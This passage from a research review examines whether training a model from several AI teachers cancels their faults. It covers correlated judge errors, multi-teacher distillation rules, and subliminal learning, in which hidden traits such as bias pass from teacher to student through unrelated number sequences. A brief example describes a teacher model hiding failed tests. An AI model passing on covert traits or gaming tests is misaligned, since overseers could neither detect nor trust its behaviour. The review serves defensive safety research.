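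Shared mistakes can also bias the scores a teacher gives to answers. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Across nine judges, models whose mistakes were similar to the judge's got higher scores, even after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy.

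*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning to this kind of checking. The chance that a flaw gets past a checker is the writer's average error rate times the checker's average miss rate, plus the covariance between the two. Ghanem proposes testing a checker by comparing how often it misses the writer's own flaws with how often it misses planted flaws from other sources. If it misses the writer's flaws more often, the writer and checker are not independent. A developer could run this test on any pair of models before using one to score the other's training data.

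### Votes that lose to the best member

Kohli's panel of nine judges came from seven model families, but their votes were equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones. In the main test, the judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority label as the right answer. All nine judges were right on 290 of 1,000 pairs and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been expected to be wrong on fewer than one pair.

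Judges from the same model family had only slightly more correlated errors than judges from different families, averaging about 0.44 and 0.39 respectively. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from rival companies. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the seven votes were equivalent to just 1.93 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their mistakes more alike.

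Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, held a similar vote among fifteen models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it.

| Test | Majority vote | Best single model | Vote if errors were independent |
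|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set (Kohli) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set (Kohli) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (Kohli) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two responses (Kohli) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Colombian law (Manrique and colleagues) | 84.3% | 90.5% | not calculated |

The best model is a demanding comparison, because identifying it requires the answer key. Voting beat the average model by nearly ten points on Colombian law, where the fifteen models averaged about 75%, and by four or five points on the first set of sentence pairs. A developer who cannot tell which teacher is best can therefore still benefit from asking several, though using the best teacher alone may work better if the developer can identify it. Kohli tried weighting the judges by their known accuracy and estimating their reliability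 from their patterns of agreement, but these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual vote and a vote among independent judges.

People seemed much more independent than the models on the same sentence pairs. Ten human labels were equivalent to 5.79 independent ones. By the same formula, nine would be equivalent to about 5.5, compared with 2.18 for the nine models. However, the answer key came from the same hundred people, so if most of them misread a pair, their mistake was scored as the right answer. Kohli also sampled the ten labels from the pooled answers to each pair without tracking who gave which answer, which hides any tendency of particular people to make mistakes on the same pairs. The real gap between people and models is therefore probably smaller than the measured one.

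### Estimates and forecasts

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, studied numerical estimates, which averaging might improve even when voting would not. They gave fifteen open-weight models 529 Fermi questions, which require a rough estimate of a quantity such as the number of piano tuners in a city. Each model answered each question about 350 times, and they measured its errors in powers of ten. The correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families.

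At these correlations, thirty answers from one model are worth about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models about 1.65. A model's repeated answers to one question scattered independently around its own average, but that average was itself wrong, usually in the same direction as other models' averages. Averaging cannot remove this kind of bias. Averaging thirty answers from one model typically reduced the error by 1.7%, whereas unbiased and independent answers would have reduced it by at least 74%. Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams built from each model alone. However, none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than a team made up entirely of the best model. The models were fairly small, with at most 72 billion parameters.

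The forecasting study *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation between models from different companies, but its figure is harder to interpret. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro contrasts this with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

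Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Every forecaster's error on a question therefore contains the same outcome, which raises the correlation between their errors. If two forecasters gave numbers unrelated to each other or to the events, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86. The figure of 0.77 is thus weak evidence that the models share particular misconceptions. Their shared bias is more telling. All three overestimated the chance that an event would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

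### Hard questions, faulty answer keys and unusual tasks

Separately developed models might make the same mistakes only because some questions are hard, rather than because the models have something special in common. In Eckhardt and Lee's sense this is true by definition, since a question is hard, as measured by θ, if many models get it wrong. Testing the explanation therefore requires a separate measure of difficulty. Kohli used disagreement among the human annotators, and simulated judges that voted independently within easy, medium and hard groups of sentence pairs. Difficulty measured this way explained 6.8% of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy on the first set of pairs, or 13.5% with ten finer groups. Even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, nine votes were worth only 2.67 independent ones. This test doesn't explain why models find some questions hard that people find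 easy, and a group of AI teachers most needs outside help on those questions.

Goel and colleagues measured a question's difficulty by the share of models that answered it correctly. Similarity between models was nearly constant across difficulty levels and rose only slightly on the hardest questions. In the Fermi study, all the models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. This shared tendency explained about 17% of the question-to-question variation in a typical model's average error, and different models' errors were still strongly correlated after the researchers removed its effect.

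A faulty answer key is a more serious problem for the claim that better models share more mistakes. If the key is wrong and two good models both give the true answer, they appear to have made the same error. If 3% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, those questions make up at most 3 of the 40 percentage points of apparent errors for models that score 60%, but could make up 3 of the 10 for models that score 90%. Agreement on "errors" would then rise with accuracy even if the models were not becoming more alike. Goel and colleagues' check on difficulty partly addresses this, because questions with faulty keys should be among those that the fewest models get "right", and similarity on those questions was only slightly higher. Faulty keys could still contribute to the trend.

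Errors in the answer keys cannot explain all of the overlap. Fortuna and Bertalanič audited the answers in their key and flagged 5.5% as possibly wrong, but removing these changed the models' common error per question by only about 5%. Manrique and colleagues found that some of their hardest questions were unfair, for example because they referred to a document the models never received. But there were only five questions that all fifteen models got wrong, and an unfair question counts against the best model as well as the vote. In the interceptor program, using the circle through three points is an error regardless of the answer key.

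The tasks vary enough that no single odd test can explain the pattern, but they all call for a short answer or a program that a computer can check. Much of what a successor learns from its teachers is longer and less clearly defined, such as how to plan a project or when to ask for help. Models may share more or fewer mistakes in such work, and these measurements give little indication of which.

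### Shared text, convergence and hidden ancestry

Models from different companies could fail together because they learned from the same text. Ghanem points out that switching vendors changes only some of what two models have in common, and that their public training text usually still overlaps. Spiro found a hint that models copy human misjudgements. Before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters were over- and underconfident about much the same topics as the models later were. The correlation was 0.87, but it rests on only five topics, and the resemblance vanished in a smaller set of later questions. Some shared mistakes need no copying, since the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment had never seen each other's work and still failed on the same inputs.

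Models may also converge as they become more capable. Manrique and colleagues saw signs of this when they grouped models by how often they gave the same answers. Claude Opus 4.5 was grouped with Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other strong models, not with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the cause could be training data rather than capability itself. Stronger models have often trained on more of the same text, and many are newer, so the web pages they learned from contain more writing by earlier models. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with capability among models with instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. They suggest this is because developers used similar instruction data. Using a different network design did not clearly reduce the similarity, although they could test only one, Mamba, in a handful of comparisons.

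Models may also share mistakes because one learned from the other's outputs, or because both learned from a third model. Goel and colleagues compared models from different developers partly to exclude such inheritance, but this excludes it only within a company. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. They knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. For comparison, two Llama models, one of them a version of the Llama language model that Meta had extended to handle images, agreed on 97% of their shared errors.

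US agencies have made broader claims of hidden ancestry. On 8 September 2026, three security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

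If the accusation is right, a developer who chooses one American and one Chinese teacher may be choosing two members of the same lineage. That would explain the resemblance between Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's GPT models in *Chain-of-Models*, though similar training text could too. The weak family effects in Kohli's panel and the Fermi study have the same two possible explanations. Learning from rival companies' models or training on common text would make pairs from different families almost as similar as pairs from the same family.

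The measurements show that models' mistakes overlap, but not how much each cause contributes. Known ancestry plays some part, since models with the same developer or base architecture agreed more in the HuggingFace data. The other causes are hard to separate because the studies observed finished models whose training data are mostly secret. To separate them, researchers would have to train models from scratch, vary how much text they share and how much of it comes from other models, and compare their mistakes.

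Developers can choose teachers without settling this. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) built groups one model at a time, adding whichever model brought the most new information about the right answer. On medical questions, general-knowledge questions and film reviews, these groups did better than groups of the same size containing the most accurate models. The method needs questions with known answers to measure how the models' errors overlap. A developer who picks teachers this way assumes that their errors overlap no more on questions nobody has checked.

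## Distilling several teachers into one student

Teachers with different faults help a successor only if training combines them so that the faults cancel out. The method that developers of large models describe most often is meant to merge skills instead. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model at mathematics by rewarding correct answers, and at programming by rewarding code that passes its tests. When they apply it to every kind of task at once, improving the model in one area can make it worse in another. It is easier to train a specialist for each area and then train one student to learn from all of them.

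### One teacher for each question

*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in three stages. The developer first trains a base model on a broad mix of examples and saves a checkpoint. Several copies of the checkpoint then go through reinforcement learning in parallel, each in one domain, and become the teachers. Finally, another copy of the checkpoint becomes the student. The teachers are therefore same-origin teachers, meaning that they were trained from the same checkpoint the student starts from.

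Each step of the final stage works as follows:

1. The training program draws a batch of prompts, each belonging to a known domain.
2. The student writes a response to each prompt.
3. The program sends each response to the teacher for that domain, which reads it and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position.
4. The program adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to that teacher's.

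The gap that step 4 reduces is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which swaps the teacher's probabilities p and the student's probabilities q in the ordinary (forward) version:

reverse divergence = Σ q(v) log(q(v)/p(v)), summed over every possible next token v

In the story of the tracks by the henhouse, the forward divergence is 0.24 and the reverse is 0.29. The forward divergence grows large when the student assigns a low probability to something the teacher assigns a high one, and the reverse divergence grows large when the student assigns a high probability to something the teacher assigns a low one.

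A simple implementation rewards only the token the student wrote, using log(p/q). In the henhouse story, the teacher wrongly favours "cat". A student that writes "cat" gets a reward of 0.59, and one that writes "fox", the right answer, gets a penalty of 0.41. No other teacher scores the response, so nothing offsets the penalty.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, with specialist teachers for mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. On a scale where 0 is the student before this training and 1 is the level of the teachers, their student reached 0.94. Joint reinforcement learning on all three domains reached 0.88, training on text the teachers wrote reached 0.82, and averaging the teachers' weights reached 0.33. The method also worked on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, a much larger model, which matched or beat its teachers on five of seven tests.

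*MOPD-Router* (2026) lists four other large models whose developers use multi-teacher on-policy distillation: GLM-5, Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2. None is from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Developers also vary the method. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) reports that Xiaomi combined the teachers' scores with rewards for successful outcomes, which gives the student some evidence that does not come from a teacher.

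*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is ambiguous about whether every teacher scores every response. DeepSeek reports using more than ten teachers and gives the training loss as a weighted sum of the reverse divergences from all of them. Read literally, this means that every teacher scores every response. But DeepSeek also explains that the student learns from the expert relevant to the task, such as the mathematics expert for mathematical reasoning. The software sorts training samples by teacher so that it needs to hold only one teacher's output layer in memory at a time. Both details suggest that each sample has a single teacher. If so, the weights set how much each domain counts rather than combining several teachers' scores for one response. DeepSeek writes that the weights typically depend on each expert's "relative importance" but does not publish their values.

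A teacher's real influence can also differ from its intended share. Song and Zheng describe an experiment in which instruction following supplied about a fifth of the prompts but only 1% of the tokens that teachers scored, because answers in mathematics and programming were much longer.

### Why routing cancels no errors

Condorcet's theorem is about a panel that votes on every case, whereas routing sends each prompt to only one teacher. Suppose that three teachers each handle a third of the questions and are wrong on 4%, 10% and 16% of their own share. A student that copies them perfectly is wrong on 10% of all questions, whether the teachers' mistakes always coincide or never do, because each question goes to only one teacher. The independence of the teachers' errors, which is the second premise of the argument for several teachers, therefore does not affect the student's error rate.

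Routing limits how much of the training a bad teacher can influence. If only the programming specialist hides failed tests, its scores encourage the habit only on programming prompts. But the student has a single set of weights, so it may carry the habit into other work. A fault in the original checkpoint is worse, because the student and all its teachers start with it. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the checkpoint had already learned instruction following from examples generated by gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model. All three specialists would have started their separate training with any error the checkpoint picked up from those examples.

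Ma and colleagues repeated the process by using their finished student as the starting point for new mathematics and instruction-following teachers, then training the student again. Its score rose from 0.94 to 0.99. But this also extended the teachers' shared ancestry, because both new teachers descended from the first student and could have inherited any fault it had kept.

### What averaging would do instead

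A developer could have every teacher score every response and minimise the weighted sum of the divergences. The result depends on the direction of the divergence. Let p_i(v) be teacher i's probability for option v, let q(v) be the student's, and let the weights w_i add up to 1. For the reverse divergence, the sum is:

Σ_i w_i Σ_v q(v) log(q(v)/p_i(v)) = Σ_v q(v) log(q(v)/G(v))

Here G(v) is the weighted geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities for v, which is the product of those probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. Its values usually add up to less than 1 across the options, so let Z be their total and let g(v) = G(v)/Z. The sum then equals the reverse divergence between the student and g, minus log Z. The student cannot change Z, and the divergence is smallest when q equals g, so the student learns the normalised geometric mean of its teachers' probabilities.

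For the forward divergence, the sum is:

Σ_i w_i Σ_v p_i(v) log(p_i(v)/q(v)) = constant − Σ_v m(v) log q(v)

The constant depends only on the teachers, and m(v) is the weighted arithmetic average of their probabilities. The remaining term is smallest when q equals m, so the student learns the ordinary mixture.

Suppose a question has one good answer and one bad one. Two sound teachers give the bad answer a probability of 0.01, and a faulty teacher gives it 0.9. With equal weights, the mixture gives it (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.9)/3, or 0.31. The geometric mean of the three probabilities is 0.045 for the bad answer and 0.461 for the good one. Dividing 0.045 by the sum of these two means gives the bad answer a probability of 0.09.

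The developer could also minimise the sum of the absolute differences between the student's probabilities and each teacher's, which leads to the median. Lowering the student's probability for the bad answer towards 0.01 brings it closer to two teachers and further from only one, so the sum keeps falling until that probability reaches 0.01. Of these training rules, this one is the closest to a majority vote.

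| How the student learns | Bad answer, one faulty teacher | Bad answer, all three faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Routing to the faulty teacher | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Routing to a sound teacher | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Arithmetic mixture | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| Geometric mean | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Median | 0.01 | 0.90 |

None of the rules helps when all three teachers share the fault. A majority vote on answers drawn from the three teachers would be even worse in that case, giving the bad answer 97% of the time. If only one teacher had the fault, the vote would give the bad answer about 2% of the time.

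The geometric mean does well here because it gives each teacher something like a veto, but the veto can also remove a good answer. If two teachers give the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the third gives it 0.0001, the mixture still gives it 0.60, but the geometric mean gives it only 0.17. Song and Zheng report similar constructed examples from Di and colleagues, in which a teacher with a small weight suppresses useful responses.

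The derivation is exact for a single choice, but a language model makes thousands of choices in a row. Song and Zheng point out that taking the geometric mean over whole responses generally gives different next-token probabilities from taking it at each token. One reason is that teachers can agree on an opening word but disagree about everything that could follow it. The student may also be too small to match either average. The table therefore shows each rule's target, which a trained student may not reach.

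Routing avoids averaging only because similar questions go to the same teacher. If the program picked a teacher at random for each prompt, the student would learn from every teacher on every kind of question. Its expected loss would equal the weighted sum above, and training would pull the student towards the teachers' average.

### The cost of averaging, and ways to reduce it

Developers have good reason to prefer routing, because a specialist is usually weaker outside its field. *Latent-MOPD* (Fang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) trained a student from three related specialists in mathematics, code and logic. On a scale where 1 is the best teacher's level on each test, the student reached 0.79 with equal averaging and 0.90 with routing. This is the problem of weak voters again, because equal weights let two non-specialists dilute the specialist's contribution.

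Weighting the teachers by confidence has worked poorly. *MOPD-Router* compares several ways to weight three teachers at each token. On training data without domain labels, equal weights gave a four-billion-parameter student an average score of 47.9, and giving more weight to confident teachers raised this only to 48.1. A method called ExpertAlign reached 53.8. It compares each specialist with the base model they all came from, and uses a specialist's guidance only where it points in the same direction as what that specialist learned in its own training.

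ExpertAlign shows that a student can learn from several teachers on one question without losing skill. On data with domain labels, it beat routing by about four points. It is less promising as a filter for faults, because a bad habit that a specialist acquired during its own training passes the test as easily as a skill does. A sound teacher may also get no weight if its advice reflects only what the base model already knew.

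*Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (Lin, Long et al., 2026) tests a rule closer to a vote. Every teacher scores each token the student writes. If all of them give the token a higher probability than the student does, the student gets a reward of +1, and if all give it a lower one, the reward is −1. When they disagree, the teacher for the relevant domain decides the reward, except that the reward is zero if another teacher's probability differs from the student's in the opposite direction by a factor of more than about 2.2.

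If the faulty teacher in the earlier example is the domain teacher, the student can still learn much of its fault under this rule. When the student writes the bad answer, the reward drops to zero once the student's probability for that answer passes about 0.02, because the sound teachers' 0.01 is then more than 2.2 times smaller. When the student writes the good answer, the faulty teacher penalises it, and the sound teachers' 0.99 blocks that penalty only after the student's probability for the good answer has fallen to about 0.45. The bad answer's probability can therefore rise to about 0.55, compared with 0.90 when routing to the faulty teacher and 0.31 with the mixture. A student that already gave the bad answer 0.7 would stay there, because both answers would earn zero reward.

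With a mathematics teacher and a programming teacher, the rule beat routing on all nine tests. The largest gain was on a set of programming problems, where the score rose from 27.9 to 32.9. In a stricter version, where any disagreement blocked the domain teacher, over 90% of tokens eventually earned no reward, and the student did about as well as with routing. Both teachers came from the same Qwen model, so the experiment did not test whether the rule works with teachers from different lineages.

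### Why training favours related teachers

Ma and colleagues also tested a teacher that does not share the student's origin. They replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that is better at mathematics, and left the other teachers, the data and the training settings unchanged. The initial divergence between student and teacher rose from about 0.04 to about 0.19 per token. They measured the effect of the change on two sets of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for secondary-school students.

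| Mathematics teacher and loss | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None (student before distillation) | 45.4% | 54.5% |
| Same-origin, written token only | 51.5% | 65.3% |
| Same-origin, top 64 tokens | 51.8% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, written token only | 45.6% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, top 64 tokens | 0.9% | 0.4% |

The "top 64 tokens" version of the loss compares the two models on the teacher's 64 most probable tokens at each position, instead of only on the token the student wrote. The two versions performed similarly with the same-origin teacher. With the larger model, the version that used only the written token left the student no better on the 2025 problems and worse on the 2026 ones, while training with the top-64 version collapsed after about 18 steps. The damage was mostly in mathematics. Software engineering scores held up in both runs, and instruction following declined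 only in the run that collapsed.

On-policy distillation is vulnerable to this because the teacher scores text it would not have written. When the two models have different habits, the teacher gives many of the student's tokens a low probability, so most of the feedback is negative. A penalty on one token carries no information about which token the student should use instead. In the run that used only the written token, the student's choices became steadily less varied. The teacher's feedback may also be less reliable partway through an unfamiliar solution. A teacher with the same origin as the student gives a high probability to most of what the student writes, and the remaining differences come mainly from the teacher's specialist training.

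The experiment changed the teacher's size, training and ancestry together, so it cannot show which change caused the collapse. Different training settings might also have prevented it. Still, the replacement teacher disrupted training even though it belonged to the same Qwen3 family as the student. A developer who wants teachers with unrelated faults would have to use models much less closely related to the student.

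However, stability and independence need not conflict, because the divergence counts every difference in wording, whether or not it affects the answer. Two teachers can have a large divergence because one begins a sentence with "so" and the other with "therefore", even if they make the same mistakes. Teachers can also agree on every token except the one that gives the answer. A developer could in principle look for teachers that write like the student but make different errors.

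### Teachers of different origin

Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Composing What Each Teacher Learned*, try to remove the differences in habit. A language model computes a score for each possible token, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Their method, Delta Distillation, subtracts the logits of the base model from which each teacher came:

target logits = student's starting logits + Σ_i (teacher i's logits − its base model's logits)

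The student then learns only what each teacher's later training changed. With two teachers, this reduced the divergence between target and student from 0.152 to 0.031 but made little difference to accuracy. With three, it raised the average mathematics score to 33.5%, from 29.4% when the teachers were combined without the subtraction. The teachers themselves still scored much higher, between 47% and 59% on the same tests.

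The subtraction also removes much of the benefit of a different lineage, because only what the teacher learned after its base training can correct the student. Suppose the student's base model is wrong about a drug, the base model of a teacher from another company is right, and the teacher's later training didn't cover the drug. The teacher's logits on that subject then equal its base model's, so the difference is zero and the student keeps its mistake.

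The formula adds the teachers' changes without averaging them, so it can also amplify a fault they share. Suppose the student starts with a 0.10 probability of giving a bad answer, and each teacher's later training raised that answer's logit by 1 relative to the good answer's. One teacher would raise the student's probability to 0.23, and three teachers with the same fault would raise it to 0.69.

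Fang, Hong and colleagues kept the teachers' habits and also trained the student to match some of the teacher's hidden states, the internal numbers from which a model computes its predictions. With related teachers of the student's own size, this raised the student's score from 0.90 to 1.05, slightly above the best teachers' level. With larger teachers that other groups had developed separately, the student scored only 0.16 with routing alone and at most 0.27 with hidden states added.

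The larger teachers were stronger, which makes the scale more demanding, but the raw scores show the same problem. On the 2024 AIME problems, the student trained with routing scored 46.0% with related teachers and only 36.5% with the stronger, separately developed ones. However, Fang, Hong and colleagues used only models built on Qwen designs. The larger teachers were also several times the student's size, so the result cannot separate the effect of ancestry from the effect of size.

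Models from different companies often divide text into different tokens, which makes it harder to distill them into one student. Meta's Llama 3 models treat the number 201 as one token, while Qwen3 models use three, one for each digit. The student's and teacher's probabilities then refer to different tokens. Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues (2026) solve this in *X-Token* by lining up stretches of text and using a table that translates one model's tokens into the other's. They trained a small Llama model using teachers from Alibaba, Microsoft and Meta. Combining teachers with complementary strengths, such as mathematics and general knowledge, raised average accuracy by 1.3 points over the best single teacher. As in *MOPD-Router*, weighting teachers by confidence did not help, and fixed weights worked best.

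This experiment comes closest to the safety proposal, because its teachers came from different companies and taught the student on the same text. It also avoided the instability of on-policy distillation, because the student learned from existing documents instead of its own writing. The loss was a weighted sum of forward divergences, which pulls the student towards the teachers' arithmetic mixture. Sreenivas and colleagues also trained the student to predict the actual next token in each document, and made this part of the loss as large as the teachers' part. The documents could therefore contradict an error that all the teachers shared, unless the documents contained it too.

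*ACTD* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit from using three teachers with different tokenizers. The student averaged 29.0% on five mathematics tests, compared with 27.8% for the best single teacher. The loss adds up absolute differences between probabilities, so in a simple two-option case it leads to the median of the teachers' probabilities and would ignore a lone faulty teacher. It was chosen to limit the noise from translating between vocabularies, though, not for this property. An older method, adapted for comparison, did slightly worse with three teachers (24.1%) than with its best single one (24.5%).

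DeepSeek had made all three teachers by training Qwen and Llama models on the output of its own R1 models. The teachers started from different weights but learned to reason from closely related text, which is one reason models from different families can fail together.

The simplest alternative is to train the student on text from all the teachers. This doesn't require access to their probabilities, so it works even with a rival company's model. Training on an equal share of each teacher's text pulls the student towards the arithmetic mixture, including the faulty teacher's share of bad answers. When Zhang and colleagues tried it, their student scored 20.9%, compared with 20.0% before training and 22.5% after training on reference solutions. This result is weak evidence against the approach in general, because Ma and colleagues' student gained much more from text written by related specialists.

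One advantage of text is that the developer can check it before training. Song and Zheng describe a system by He and colleagues that uses a teacher's advice on a question only if the teacher answered it correctly. Without this check, the student could end up worse than before training. The check did not help every student, but because it uses evidence from outside the group of teachers, it can catch an error that all of them make, unlike an average or a vote.

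### Do the student's errors become more independent?

These studies judge students mainly by test scores. A higher score could mean that the teachers corrected one another, or only that each supplied a skill the others lacked. The 1.3-point gain in *X-Token* fits either explanation. None of the studies appears to report whether students with several teachers avoid the mistakes that only one teacher makes but keep the mistakes that all the teachers share.

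Xu and colleagues come closest, because they measured how far the teachers' signals point in the same direction. They used the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. After they subtracted the base models' logits, the cosine between their two teachers was −0.02. But this compares changes in the logits, not mistakes, so a mathematics specialist and a science specialist could have learned unrelated things in their later training and still share every error they inherited.

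Researchers could test this directly with existing training methods. They would record each teacher's answer to every test question, sort the questions by which teachers got them wrong, and compare a student of one teacher with a student of several. If combining teachers works as the safety argument requires, the second student should make fewer errors on questions that only one teacher got wrong, and about as many on questions that all of them got wrong. Routing should not reduce errors on questions within the faulty teacher's domain. Researchers could also plant a fault in one teacher, then in all of them, and repeat the test each time to see how closely real students match the arithmetic for each rule.

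## Whether several teachers cancel hidden traits

A vote or an average can correct a teacher's wrong answer when the other teachers answer the same question correctly. But in subliminal learning, a student acquires a teacher's trait from text unrelated to that trait, so no answer in the training data looks wrong. It is less obvious whether several teachers would correct one another's faults in this case.

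Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues discovered the effect. Hughes reports in *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* that they posted their study in 2025 and *Nature* published it in 2026. In the main experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a student on those numbers. The student came from the same model as the teacher and never saw the instruction, but it developed a preference for owls.

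In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with cats, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 10,000 number sequences from the teacher and had another AI model screen them for any link to cats, such as the number 9 for a cat's nine lives. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 2% of the time before training and 68% of the time afterwards. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code.

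A developer can search training data for goblins, but searching these numbers would find nothing. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, give the example of a politically biased model that passes its bias to its successors through the code or mathematics it writes for them. The effect is fragile, though, and Egan and colleagues note that two other groups saw it disappear when the student's system prompt (its standing instructions) differed between training and testing.

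### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that partly explains the transfer. It applies when a teacher and a student start with the same weights and training has changed the teacher's weights only slightly. If the student then takes one small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs, its weights move towards the teacher's on average, whatever those outputs are about.

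A model with only two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Both weights start at 0. The model's output on number questions is a + b, and its liking for owls is a. Training the teacher to like owls raises a to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. A student with the same starting weights then trains to match that output. Since a and b affect the output equally, training raises both equally until each is 0.5. The student ends up with half the teacher's liking for owls, although none of its training examples were about owls.

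In a real network, let δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be a table of how much each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. A small step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η sets the size of the step. Multiplying this change by δ, weight by weight, and adding the results gives η|Jδ|². This is never negative, so the step never moves the student's weights in a direction opposed to δ. The argument holds whatever the outputs are about. However, the theorem covers only a small step, so it does not predict how much of a trait a student will have after ordinary training.

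The argument fails when the teacher and student have different starting weights. The gap between their outputs then reflects every difference between them, not just what the teacher recently learned. The student may also use its weights differently. If its liking for owls were a − b instead of a, raising both weights equally would leave that liking at zero. Cloud and colleagues did not find transfer between models with independent starting weights, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer requires a shared start.

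Blank and colleagues reached a similar view by examining the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads. Telling a model that it loves cats shifts its activations in a roughly constant direction, called a steering vector. Training on the teacher's number sequences shifted the student's activations in a similar way. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the sequences, the student acquired almost none of the preference for cats. Different models represent the same idea with different directions, which would explain why a trait does not pass between them.

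These findings made separate lineages look like a remedy. If hidden traits pass only between closely related models, a developer could avoid them by choosing teachers unrelated to the student, without knowing what the traits are. But on-policy distillation tends to be more stable with same-origin teachers, which are also the most likely to pass on such traits.

### Averaging teachers with different starting weights

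Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, tested several teachers directly, using small networks that read handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. A teacher learned to classify digits with the first ten. The student saw only random noise and learned to match the teacher's three spare outputs. The hidden trait was the skill of classifying digits, which Chauhan and Shah measured by testing the student on real digits, using the ten outputs it had never trained. A student with the same starting weights as its teacher was right 64.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

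Next, they averaged the spare outputs of several teachers. Each additional teacher had its own random starting weights.

| Number of teachers | Student's accuracy | Information about the digit in the averaged signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | 1.84 bits |
| 2 | 34.8% | 2.00 bits |
| 3 | 24.3% | 1.95 bits |
| 5 | 19.8% | 1.84 bits |

Identifying a digit with certainty would take 3.32 bits. The averaged signal carried about as much information with five teachers as with one, but the student could no longer use it. The small differences in the last column are within the measurement error. Chauhan and Shah explain that shared starting weights act as a common code, and that teachers with other starting weights encode the digits in incompatible ways. Averaging also makes a signal less variable, which might have made it harder to learn from, so they scaled the five-teacher signal back up. The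 student's accuracy fell further, to about 14%.

Chauhan and Shah call 19.8% "essentially chance", but it is nearly twice the accuracy of guessing. The experiment also does not establish whether the extra teachers' signals cancelled one another. Apparently only the first teacher shared the student's starting weights, so the others may have masked the only signal the student could learn from.

A single teacher can also fail to pass on a trait in this way, even when its student started from the same weights. When Chauhan and Shah trained a teacher with larger steps, it still classified 94.8% of digits correctly, but its student did no better than guessing because the teacher's weights had moved too far from the shared start.

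Chauhan and Shah acknowledge that these networks differ greatly from a language model. They also did not test whether a student of several teachers keeps the abilities that its developer wants. They consider this plausible, given the variety among the teachers, but present it only as a proposal. The experiment removed a hidden skill by making it unreadable, and a developer would need to know that useful skills do not disappear with it.

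### Traits that cross between lineages

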